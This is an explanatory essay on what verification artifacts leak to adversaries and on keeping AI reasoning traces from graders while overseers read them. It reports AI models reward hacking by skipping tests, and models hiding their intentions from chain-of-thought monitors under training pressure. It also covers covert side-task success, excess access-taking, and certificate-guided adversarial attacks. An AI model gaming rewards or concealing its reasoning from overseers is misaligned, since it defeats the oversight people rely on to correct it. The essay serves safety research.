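A firm that gives its agent a fixed opening price and a spending limit will want evidence that the agent keeps to them. The seller may want evidence too, for example that the agent has authority to pay. Isolation keeps proofs, certificates and test results from the seller unless the agent sends them as one of its actions. Any that do reach the seller usually reveal more than the fact that a check passed.

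### What each kind of artifact reveals

| Artifact | What it establishes | What else a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A property holds in every case the proof covers | The assumptions, and the cases it leaves out |
| Robustness certificate | No change to an input below a certain size alters the answer | How large a change an attacker needs |
| Test suite with results | The system passed these tests | The tests it failed, and those nobody thought of |
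| Log of an agent's self-checks | The agent checked its plan | The limits and facts it checked against |
| Hardware attestation | A particular chip is running particular software | Which software it is, and which attacks the chip's maker excludes |

Test results and self-check logs are often the most revealing, because developers write them for their own use. Suppose the firm runs its agent through 200 simulated negotiations and the agent overpays in six, each time against a seller who claims that the offer expires at midnight. A seller who saw those results would set a midnight deadline. A log can be even more damaging, since an entry such as "$1,000 is $100 below the limit" reveals that the agent's limit is $1,100.

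Some designs would have agents produce proofs as they work. In *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy propose an operating system called Bastion that could require an agent to prove, before acting, that an action is likely to have the intended effect. Such a proof would have to state the facts and causal assumptions behind the action, so it would resemble a reasoning trace in a stricter format. Only the program that approves the action needs to see the proof.

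A hardware attestation is a statement, signed with a key built into a chip, that identifies the software the chip is running. If a seller recognises a standard purchasing agent from its attestation, it knows which copy to practise on. Attestation also has declared limits that an adversary can use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so anyone with access to the machine knows what to try.

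### Where a guarantee ends

A proof is useful only if it states exactly what it covers, but that also shows an attacker what it doesn't cover. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

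EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs, each of which feeds input to part of a library. They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

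An attacker can turn this description into a list of places to look:

- inputs of 64 MB or more
- programs that use several threads
- versions compiled for other processors
- library functions that the test programs never call
- wrong results that don't cause a crash or a failed check

None of these necessarily contains a bug, and an attacker could have thought of them without the proofs. The proofs help an attacker mainly by ruling out everything else. Suppose an attacker knows that one of ten modules has a bug, and each is equally likely to have it. If a published proof rules out eight of them, the chance for each of the other two rises from 10% to 50%. Defenders can narrow their search in the same way.

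Failed proofs give an attacker a more specific guide. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe. A proof can fail because the code has a bug or because the proof is too difficult, but an attacker with limited time would have reason to start with these programs. The published proofs are for programs whose code needed no changes. Proofs about repaired code would add another risk, because anyone could compare the repaired code with the original and find the flaw in copies that nobody had updated.

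Later proofs can move these boundaries. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors. The proof covers the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

A proof applies only to the system as it is described, so an attacker will look for places where the real system differs from the description, such as a device that breaks the seL4 proof's assumption about memory access. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to write, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

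The scope of the buying agent's certificate may itself reveal the secret, for example by naming the agent's $1,100 limit. The firm could instead certify that the agent never exceeds whatever limit is in its private settings file. An auditor can check that claim for all possible limits without learning the real one.

### How certificates can help an attacker

Robustness certificates provide the clearest experimental evidence that a true guarantee can help an attacker. They address adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A certificate with radius r guarantees that no change smaller than r will alter the model's answer.

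One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts how often the classifier gives each label. If σ is the amount of noise, p₁ a lower bound on the winning label's share and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, then:

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

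Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used these radii to attack image classifiers that were small by today's standards. Their attack has two stages:

1. The attacker starts from the original image and jumps beyond its certified radius, because a search inside it is bound to fail. The attacker repeats this from each new position until the label changes.
2. The altered image has a certificate too, which guarantees that all images within its radius get the same wrong label. The attacker can therefore move back towards the original by almost that distance without losing the wrong label, and then repeat the step.

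The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that doesn't use certificates, at the lower of two noise levels. The size of a change is the distance between the two images, and the medians include only successful attacks.

| Images | Uses certificates? | Success rate | Median change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Yes | 90% | 2.02 | 0.34 s |
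| MNIST (digits) | No | 91% | 2.17 | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | Yes | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | No | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | Yes | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | No | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 s |

On CIFAR-10, using certificates made the attack's median change to an image 10% smaller and cut the attack time by three quarters. The 44% reduction on ImageNet is harder to interpret, because the attack succeeded on fewer images and those may have been the easier ones. Across all their experiments, Cullen and colleagues report that their attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks. It also worked against certificates from a different method, interval bound propagation.

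Every certificate in these experiments was true, but the authors still recommend keeping certificates confidential. They recommend the same for the label shares, because anyone who has the shares and σ can calculate the radius. A service would then release only the winning label. The authors did not test how well this works, and an attacker could still train an imitation of the model. Withholding certificates would not hinder the predictors discussed earlier, because anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the certificates directly.

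An older attack exploits people's trust in certificates. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) made large changes to images so that the classifier gave a wrong label and a certificate for that label. A certificate covers only the inputs near the one being checked and doesn't show that the input itself is genuine.

### The argument for publishing

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design, so that only the key has to be secret. If a system's security depends on a secret design, one leak can remove its protection, and outsiders can't help find its mistakes.

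noze points out that Attestable, a company that offers proofs of AI computations, had not disclosed which proof system it used as of August 2026, so outsiders could not check whether a false proof might pass. Anthropic's proofs for the 123 libraries are easier to trust because outsiders can rerun the checks on the proofs it has published and dispute the assumptions.

Cullen and colleagues accept much of this argument. They published their attack, arguing that earlier disclosures had led to defences, but they also advise operators to withhold certificates. The two positions are compatible because Kerckhoffs's principle allows a key to stay secret. The buying firm can publish its go-between's code and the proof that the program sends only 18 messages, while keeping the ceiling and the agent's private instructions secret.

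Test failures don't fit neatly into either category. A seller might discover the midnight-deadline weakness by experiment, so it isn't a key, but publishing it before the firm has a fix would save the seller the work of finding it. The firm should give such results to an auditor and publish them once it has fixed the problem. It gains little by hiding results that a seller could easily reproduce with a copy of the agent.

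### Proving something without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof would let the firm convince the seller that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

Suppose the prover knows a secret number s, and everyone knows y = gˢ, calculated in an arithmetic where nobody can feasibly recover s from y. The prover can show knowledge of s as follows:

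1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier flips a coin and sends the result, c, which is 0 or 1.
3. The prover sends z = r + cs.
4. The verifier checks that gᶻ = t × yᶜ.

Someone who doesn't know s can prepare for one result of the coin flip but not both, and so fails half the time. The chance of passing all 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

The verifier learns nothing about s, because a program that doesn't know s, called a simulator, can produce records that look exactly like those of real proofs. The simulator guesses c, picks z at random and then computes t = gᶻ / yᶜ from them. If the verifier's coin doesn't match the guess, the simulator discards the round and tries again. The verifier could run the simulator itself, so the record of a real proof can't contain anything new about s. A real proof is still convincing because the prover can't discard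 rounds.

In general, let x be the public statement and w the secret evidence for it. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is an efficient simulator such that, for every true statement:

what the verifier sees when the prover uses w ≈ Simulator(x)

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two. The simulator never receives w, so any two secrets w and w′ that make the same statement true must lead to indistinguishable views. This is noninterference for such secrets. It has the same form as delimited release, with the statement as the information approved for release.

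The definition covers the messages in the proof but not how long the prover takes. It also assumes that the prover's software follows the protocol. If the software used the same r twice, and the verifier sent 0 once and 1 once, subtracting the two replies would reveal s. Dishonest software could also try different values of r until the last four bits of t encoded the firm's ceiling. This would take about 16 attempts, and the proof would still pass. The firm therefore has to keep the proving software out of the model's control and give it its own source of random numbers.

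### What it costs to prove a model's output

The same idea can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents this as protection against a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that designers choose which inputs stay private, so in principle the provider could keep a reasoning trace private.

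Until recently, generating such proofs was too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM (2024) would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, with a separate proof for every token. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

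Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. The table gives approximate speeds. The hardware and settings differ, so small differences between systems mean little.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | One A100 GPU | 2.6 (reading a prompt) |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Server without a GPU | 2.9 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 |
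| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 110 |

Anthropic and its collaborators released the FlashProve system in November 2026. It takes about 18 seconds for 2,000 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing per GPU as running the model. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds.

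This would be practical for a single licence purchase. The proving time would still reveal roughly how long the agent's hidden reasoning was, since a 3,200-token trace takes about 29 seconds to prove and one twice as long takes 58. To hide this, the go-between would have to hold every proof until a fixed time, as it does with replies.

FlashProve also comes with machine-checked proofs that its protocol rejects false claims and reveals no secrets. But the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the protocol in those proofs and the running code all match, and the program that generates proofs has not been formally verified. This matters more for secrecy than for rejecting false claims, because a reliable verifier catches false proofs whatever software produced them, but it can't stop that software from leaking a secret inside a valid proof.

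Faster proof methods provide less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's entire calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a calculation by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The faster method saves time by proving only a sample. The verifier receives the values of some of the model's internal calculations and the weights that produced them. Those values are part of the agent's internal reasoning, so if the firm sent this proof to a seller, it would disclose some of what isolation protects.

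### Acting on the verdict

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that its statement is true. If a firm would have supplied a proof whenever it could, its refusal to supply one reveals that the statement is false. A seller can respond to whether a proof exists without reading anyone's reasoning, as the troll does in *Troll Bridge*.

Suppose the firm's bank enforces the ceiling on the agent's payment card and signs the figure. The firm can then prove facts about the ceiling without revealing it. Without the bank's signature, the firm could give a valid proof about an invented number.

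If the seller asks for proof that the ceiling is at least $1,200, it learns as much from a proof or a refusal as it did from one truthful answer, so it again earns $600 on average. Proofs also take away a defence, because an agent could have lied when asked a question but can't prove something false.

The firm can do better by choosing for itself which statement to prove. Suppose it proves that its ceiling is at most $700 whenever this is true, and otherwise sends nothing. The table gives the seller's best price in each case, or the lower price when two would earn the same.

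| Statement to prove | Price with a proof | Price without one | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $800 | $450 | $225 |
| "At least $1,200", chosen by the seller | $1,200 | $600 | $600 | $156.25 |
| "At most $700", chosen by the buyer | $400 | $800 | $550 | $262.50 |

Both sides gain from the proof the buyer chooses, because the seller can offer a lower price to buyers who would otherwise walk away. A buyer who sends no proof reveals that their ceiling is at least $800, but loses nothing by doing so because the seller would have charged $800 anyway.

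The gain disappears if the seller can keep asking for proofs. If a firm whose ceiling is $1,100 sends no proof about $700, the seller may next ask it to prove that its ceiling is at most $1,000, and its refusal would narrow the range again. The firm should therefore decide which statements it will prove before it sets the ceiling, and have the go-between refuse every other request with the same message, even those it could easily satisfy.

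## Keeping reasoning from graders while overseers can read it

An overseer has to read the reasoning trace to check it for misbehaviour, so the trace must be hidden from some parties but not others. The buying firm wants to hide it from the seller but let its own overseer read it. The company that trains the model must also hide the trace from the grader, because the grader's scores shape how the model will reason in future.

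### What an overseer gains by reading

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks. Each attempt is called an episode, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring episodes more likely. A model can learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two hacks that appeared while OpenAI was training a model in the same family as o1. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it learned to end the program early or skip the tests.

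The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to detect these hacks. It caught 60% of them when given only the stronger model's actions and answers, and 95% when also given the reasoning trace, because the stronger model often wrote down what it was about to do.

Traces can help an overseer even though they leave things out. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model probably isn't reasoning about it in many successive steps. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, its results didn't get worse, so the model wasn't relying on hidden meanings in the wording. An overseer therefore has a better chance of spotting a complicated plan than simple misbehaviour, which may need no written reasoning.

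### Who may receive what

The permitted flows for the buying agent, in use and in training, are:

```
In use:       trace → overseer → the firm's staff
              trace → model → action → go-between → seller

In training:  trace → overseer → researchers
              trace → model → action → grader → score → model's weights
```

The seller and the grader receive no direct input from the reasoning trace or the overseer. In a replay test, replacing the trace with a different one should leave the seller's prices and the grader's scores unchanged.

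An overseer is useful only if somebody acts on its verdict, but those actions can leak information about the reasoning to the environment. Suppose the overseer can pause a negotiation so that Ana, who runs purchasing, can check the trace. The go-between then sends Carla, the seller, a new message, "under review". If the overseer mostly pauses when the agent is considering a price close to its ceiling, Carla can infer that her offer is near that ceiling, even though adding one permitted message barely increases the amount of information a reply can carry.

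The firm can avoid this by having the go-between send "refuse" at the usual time whenever the overseer intervenes. Carla then can't tell an intervention from an ordinary refusal, but the firm loses some deals that Ana would have approved. If the overseer reports only after the negotiation, the firm keeps those deals but can't stop a bad deal.

A verdict can also bypass the go-between. If the overseer reports the agent to an online marketplace and the marketplace suspends the agent's account, the marketplace is responding to the trace rather than to anything the agent did. This breaks isolation, even if suspension is the right response to a dangerous agent.

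### The path back into training

In training, information from a model's reasoning usually gets back into the training process through the researchers. When OpenAI's staff noticed the two programming hacks, they fixed the bugs that made them possible. Baker and colleagues point out that fixing only the hacks a monitor can find might slightly favour those it can't, although they had no evidence that this happened.

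Much less information about the reasoning traces reaches training when researchers act on an overseer's findings than when a grader scores the traces directly. If a grader reads the traces and gives each of a million episodes one of ten scores, the scores can carry up to 1,000,000 × log2 10, or about 3.3 million, bits of information about the traces into training. If researchers instead use the overseer's findings to make 20 yes-or-no decisions about which tasks to repair, those decisions carry at most 20 bits. The details of each repair can carry more, but researchers make far fewer repairs than a grader gives scores.

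Anthropic tries to limit this path without closing it. It doesn't train directly against its monitors or alignment audits. When one of them reveals a problem, researchers build a separate test that reproduces it, use that test to develop a fix, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. They can then use the original monitor or audit to check independently whether the fix worked.

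For example, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves more access than a task needed, so Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this. The model got no reward for completing those tasks, so it had nothing to gain from taking extra access more covertly.

Anthropic also reports an exception to its rule against training on traces. It trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, and some of the filters that selected those transcripts could read the traces. Such selection affects what the new model learns even if no grader scores a trace.

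### Why a grader should not read the trace

A model scored on its reasoning may learn to make the reasoning look good instead of behaving better. Suppose a company trains the buying agent on simulated sellers and gives it one point for every $100 it pays below its $1,100 limit. One simulated seller has a bug and accepts orders at $0. The company considers a 10-point penalty for any reasoning trace that mentions using a bug.

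| What the agent does | Score from the price alone | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $900 | 2 | 2 |
| Orders at $0 and mentions the bug in its trace | 11 | 1 |
| Orders at $0 without mentioning the bug | 11 | 11 |

Without the penalty, the agent learns to exploit the bug but gains nothing by keeping quiet about it. The overseer can read about it in the trace, and an engineer can fix it. With the penalty, an agent that has been mentioning the bug does better by paying $900, but it does best by exploiting the bug without mentioning it.

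Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor flagged its reasoning traces. A small amount of this training made the model more capable without making it cheat more. With more training, it learned to hide its intentions. It still cheated less often than a model trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of its cheating.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advises developers against putting strong training pressure on reasoning traces. It acknowledges that light pressure can help, but says developers would struggle to tell when a model had started hiding its intentions. Leaving traces untrained creates a problem for products, because they may contain material that breaks a company's rules on what users may see. The paper suggests showing users a summary written by another model, so that developers don't have to train the trace to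 be presentable.

Some safety methods would require graders to read the reasoning. Process supervision, for example, scores the steps a model takes as well as its final answer. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that future research might favour this method even if it made traces less useful for monitoring. A developer that chose it would give up some of the overseer's evidence to gain more control over how the model reasons.

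### Accidental grading at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers have exposed traces to graders by accident. At Anthropic, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the trace in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

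Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In a test of whether models could complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. That rate is still low, and the comparison can't show whether the error caused the increase because the models differ in many other ways.

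*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two other incidents. In one, an error exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The other involved the older Claude Opus 4 and seems to have been caused by unclear priorities about whether to keep traces from graders at all. Redwood points out that Anthropic's risk assessments did not rely heavily on reading traces, so preventing these errors was not among the company's top priorities.

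In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning traces of several of its released models during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

The clearest evidence of what grading a trace can do comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

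During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the traces. The model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run.

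### What OpenAI's evidence rules out

OpenAI investigated whether accidentally grading reasoning traces had made its models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that couldn't see the trace and had slightly different instructions.

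OpenAI also tracked a score for how well monitors could detect misbehaviour in the model, and the score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces, but the amounts of training it tried were not enough to change the several properties it checked. In all but one of these experiments, it graded more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model.

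Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying these models. The remaining doubt is mainly about statements so rare that these measurements would not detect their disappearance.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, so this would happen in about one in 67,000 episodes overall. Redwood Research's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A comparison between graders could easily miss such a small effect. But training at this scale involves so many episodes that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

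The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such statements. If it had, the trace would probably still reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one. But the developer would lose earlier evidence that the model had harmful goals, and might then train later models on this model's output.

OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer therefore found the evidence reasonable for someone who trusts OpenAI to report fairly, but not convincing for someone who assumes it selected the most favourable results.

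Google's result is compatible with OpenAI's. Google's penalty targeted hacking, and the traces came to mention hacking less often. OpenAI's graders could see the traces, but the traces did not measurably affect their scores. The damage seems to depend on how strongly a score responds to the reasoning, not just on whether the grader can read it.

### Preventing the error or scanning for it

OpenAI found its errors by running a system that automatically detects training on traces over records of past training. Redwood Research suggests a simpler check, having someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. The table shows the chance that at least one sample would contain a trace if the reader could draw from the whole training run.

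| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples reveal the error |
|---|---|
| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | 99.98% |
| 1.5%, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the separate Opus 4.6 error | 1% |

A reviewer would need to check about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding the smallest error, which is too many for a person to read. Redwood Research also proposes an automated check that works like the replay test for isolation. Software changes only the trace in a stored episode, runs the grader again, and checks whether the score moves by more than its normal random variation. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training.

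If developers scan only past training, the model has already learned from any exposed traces they find. A scan can also miss a grader that reacts only to a kind of trace nobody tested, just as the firm's experiments can't prove that a seller's software is isolated.

Capabilities could prevent the most common error. The training software would store the trace and the actions separately as soon as the model wrote them, and give each grader a reference only to the actions. Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic's error arose because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and any of them could expose the trace. Under this design, those groups could not expose the trace because they would not have access to it. Reviewers could concentrate on the shared program that separates traces from actions.

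Labels could catch leaks that don't involve opening the trace. Suppose a program uses an overseer's warnings to choose which transcripts will train the next model. The program needs only the warnings, but each would carry the trace's label, so the training software could reject the warning. The model's actions derive from the trace too, so a declassifier would have to release them to the grader. Researchers would also have to decide which of the overseer's findings could influence training.

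The table compares the three approaches, based on how they work and not on trials in a real training system.

| Error | Capabilities | Labels | Scan that changes the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grader receives the whole transcript | Prevent it | Block the resulting score | Finds it, perhaps after training |
| An overseer's warnings select training data | Don't prevent it if the program may read the warnings | Block it if the labels stay attached | Misses it if the scan covers only graders |
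| Nobody has decided whether graders may see traces | Prevent it if graders have no access by default | Prevent it if traces are secret by default | Finds the access but can't show whether anyone intended it |
| The model writes its reasoning in its answer | Don't prevent it | Don't prevent it if the declassifier releases whole answers | Misses it |

A developer would do best to withhold traces from graders by default and use scans to check that the separation works. Labels are worth the extra effort when overseers' findings pass through many programs or teams, because people can lose track of where a warning came from.

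### How scoring answers can change the reasoning

Even if no grader can read a trace, its scores can change how the model reasons, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training software changes the weights after each episode in proportion to:

R(a) × [∇ log π(t) + ∇ log π(a | t)]

Here, t is the trace, a is the action or answer that follows it, and R(a) is the grader's score. The model writes the trace with probability π(t), then chooses the action with probability π(a | t). The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change the weights to make the trace or the action more likely.

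The first term makes a trace more likely when a high-scoring action follows it, which is how models learn to reason usefully. It doesn't reinforce traces for looking good, because two traces that lead to the same actions earn the same score on average. The second term makes high-scoring actions more likely, but it does so by changing weights that also produce the traces.

If a grader gives the buying agent higher scores for polite, confident messages, the agent may start to write polite, confident traces too, and leave out doubts that its overseer would want to see. Researchers call this spillover. Blocking the grader's access to the trace doesn't prevent it, because training on the scores changes the weights that produce both the messages and the traces.

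Spillover may be stronger when a model doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's messages to users occasionally contain text that resembles its private reasoning. Training the model to write more pleasant messages could therefore also make its private reasoning more pleasant and less likely to mention secrets.

A researcher at Redwood Research makes an informed guess that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, and thinks spillover mattered more than the accidental grading.

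Models can also inherit effects from the training of earlier models. Anthropic begins training new models partly on transcripts from older ones, which learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover and this inheritance affect OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did.

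Overseers may also have less to read in future, since the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The buying firm's overseer should therefore check the agent's offers and payments as well as its trace. A trace with nothing suspicious in it might mean the agent is behaving well, or only that training has changed what it writes down.
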